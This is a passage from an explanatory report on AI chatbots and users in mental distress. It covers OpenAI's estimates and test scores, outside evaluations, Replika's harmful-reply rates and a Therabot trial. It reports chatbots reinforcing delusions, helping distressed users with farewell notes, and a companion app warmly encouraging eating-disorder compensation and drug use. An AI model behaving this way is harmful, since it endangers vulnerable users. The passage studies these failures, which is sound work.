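|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Rare events are hard to detect reliably, even with an accurate detector. If a detector flagged one unaffected user in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 900,000 people a week, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania.

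The table counts people in distress, some of whom may have received good advice, so it doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Estimating the number of bad replies would also require knowing how often ChatGPT fails in these conversations. OpenAI has published how much its failure rate fell, but not the rate itself. As a made-up example, if 1% of the people with suicidal plans received a dangerous reply, that would be 13,500 people a week.

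Some of these people may be telling nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Months after Rottenberg died in February 2025, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on her laptop with a ChatGPT persona that acted as her therapist. A company's estimate may therefore include people who would not appear in medical records.

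### OpenAI's tests of its own models

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the test scores of the August and October versions, and OpenAI estimates in a longer announcement how much failures fell in real conversations. In the table, a failure is a reply that breaks OpenAI's policy.

| Subject of the test | August score | October score | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in real use |
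|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% | About 80% |
| Self-harm: users at risk | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% | 65% |
| Self-harm: requests for instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% | 65% |

The single estimate of 65% for real use covers self-harm as a whole. OpenAI built the first two tests, which were new, around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. A model tested on conversations chosen for its failures will look worse than it usually is, as with the transcripts replayed to GPT-4o. This may be why test scores improved more than real conversations did in those two areas. The self-harm tests were older, and scores on them improved less than OpenAI estimated for real use.

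Clinicians also compared the new version with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the new version gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and similar conditions, 52% fewer about self-harm and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. Clinicians' ratings are a better test of clinical judgement than an automated score. But the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, so an automated score above 90% partly measures agreement with OpenAI's written policy rather than with clinicians in general.

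Progress since then has been uneven. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol was the more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests in which another AI system plays a difficult user over a long conversation and adapts to what the model writes. In these tests, Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant on self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies.

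GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it matched or beat Sol on every safety test and improved significantly in conversations where the danger is clear only from the conversation as a whole. OpenAI also tested it with a separate safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. These results are more relevant to long spirals than single-message tests are, though matching Sol on simulated self-harm conversations would not by itself reverse Sol's decline on them.

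Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, says that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's policies in about 99% of their replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but even a low failure rate adds up over a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, a 50-reply conversation would have a 39% chance of at least one violation. Real violations probably cluster in some conversations, which would leave more conversations with none. The simulated users are also more difficult than most real ones.

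### Distress that the user does not state

Models have also improved in other organisations' tests, but they still have trouble with messages that only imply distress. Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes, creative writing about suicide and similar tasks, even when the user's distress should have been obvious.

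Refusing every such request would be a poor solution, because novelists and students also write about suicide. The model has to consider the request together with what the user said earlier. A test that includes only openly suicidal messages will not measure whether it does this.

Mpathic found the same pattern in six major models, using 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns each that 50 licensed clinicians designed. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. Mpathic's separate test on eating disorders includes users who describe their behaviour as fitness or discipline. Tessa's dieting advice failed people in much the same situation, because a question about losing weight looks ordinary unless one knows who is asking.

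Companion apps may do worse than general assistants because affection is part of the product. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. A Gemini model played nine users, most with conditions such as depression, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, while Replika played their boyfriend or girlfriend. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful.

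The rate rose to 62.5% when a user with an eating disorder described ways of making up for eating, and to 56.2% when a traumatised user talked about drugs or alcohol. Each scenario lasted at most 15 turns, so these peaks are based on a few dozen replies at most. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of Replika's replies and caring in 20.7%, while disapproval was almost absent. This suggests that Replika went wrong by asking warm questions about behaviour it should have discouraged.

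The researchers deliberately chose risky scenarios, so the 15.2% is not an estimate for Replika's ordinary conversations. Simulated users also keep to a script, while real users might leave, change the subject or follow the advice. Only following the advice would cause the harm that the study is meant to predict.

Some of the protection for teenagers comes from safeguards outside the model. ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, are supposed to notify parents of possible danger, but a report described in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) found that they had failed to do so. In the same month, the child safety group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). OpenAI had reported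 in September that GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol on all six of its tests for users under 18. The model's replies can improve even if alerts fail, because the model does not send the alerts.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Many people say chatbots help them. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of Americans with a diagnosed mental health condition who used language models. Nearly half had used the models for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9% had received replies that were dismissive, incorrect, offensive or otherwise bad. In another survey, of more than 1,000 Replika users, some said the chatbot had helped them avoid acting on suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve weight, but a survey cannot include anyone who died, and satisfied users may be more willing to answer.

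Chatbots' replies often compare well with human replies too. Moore and colleagues describe a study in which people recruited online struggled to tell chatbots' replies from therapists', and rated the chatbots' replies as more empathetic and culturally competent. In another, clinical psychologists judged language models' replies to Reddit posts about mental health to be as empathetic as those of other Reddit users.

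These ratings are consistent with the poor results on delusions. Asking a client who believes they are dead to say more about it is empathetic, and a reader might rate it highly, but it leaves the delusion in place. Like the raters in *HEART*, these raters judged replies to someone else, so they could not tell whether that person got better.

In 2025, Heinz and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a language model that they had trained further on carefully prepared mental health dialogues. Adults in the United States with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used it for four weeks, and their symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the users would have recovered anyway, a possibility that surveys and chat logs cannot rule out.

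People on a waiting list receive no treatment, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or better than any other kind of regular attention. Comparing it with no treatment is still realistic for many people, since Moore and colleagues report that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it.

The trial also had safeguards that an ordinary chatbot lacks. Heinz and colleagues excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, the groups at greatest risk in the recorded cases. They also used a second model to detect crises, and had clinicians review every message Therabot sent and correct unsafe or false advice. The trial is good evidence that a specially trained and supervised chatbot can relieve common conditions, but very weak evidence about a general chatbot that a suicidal person uses alone.
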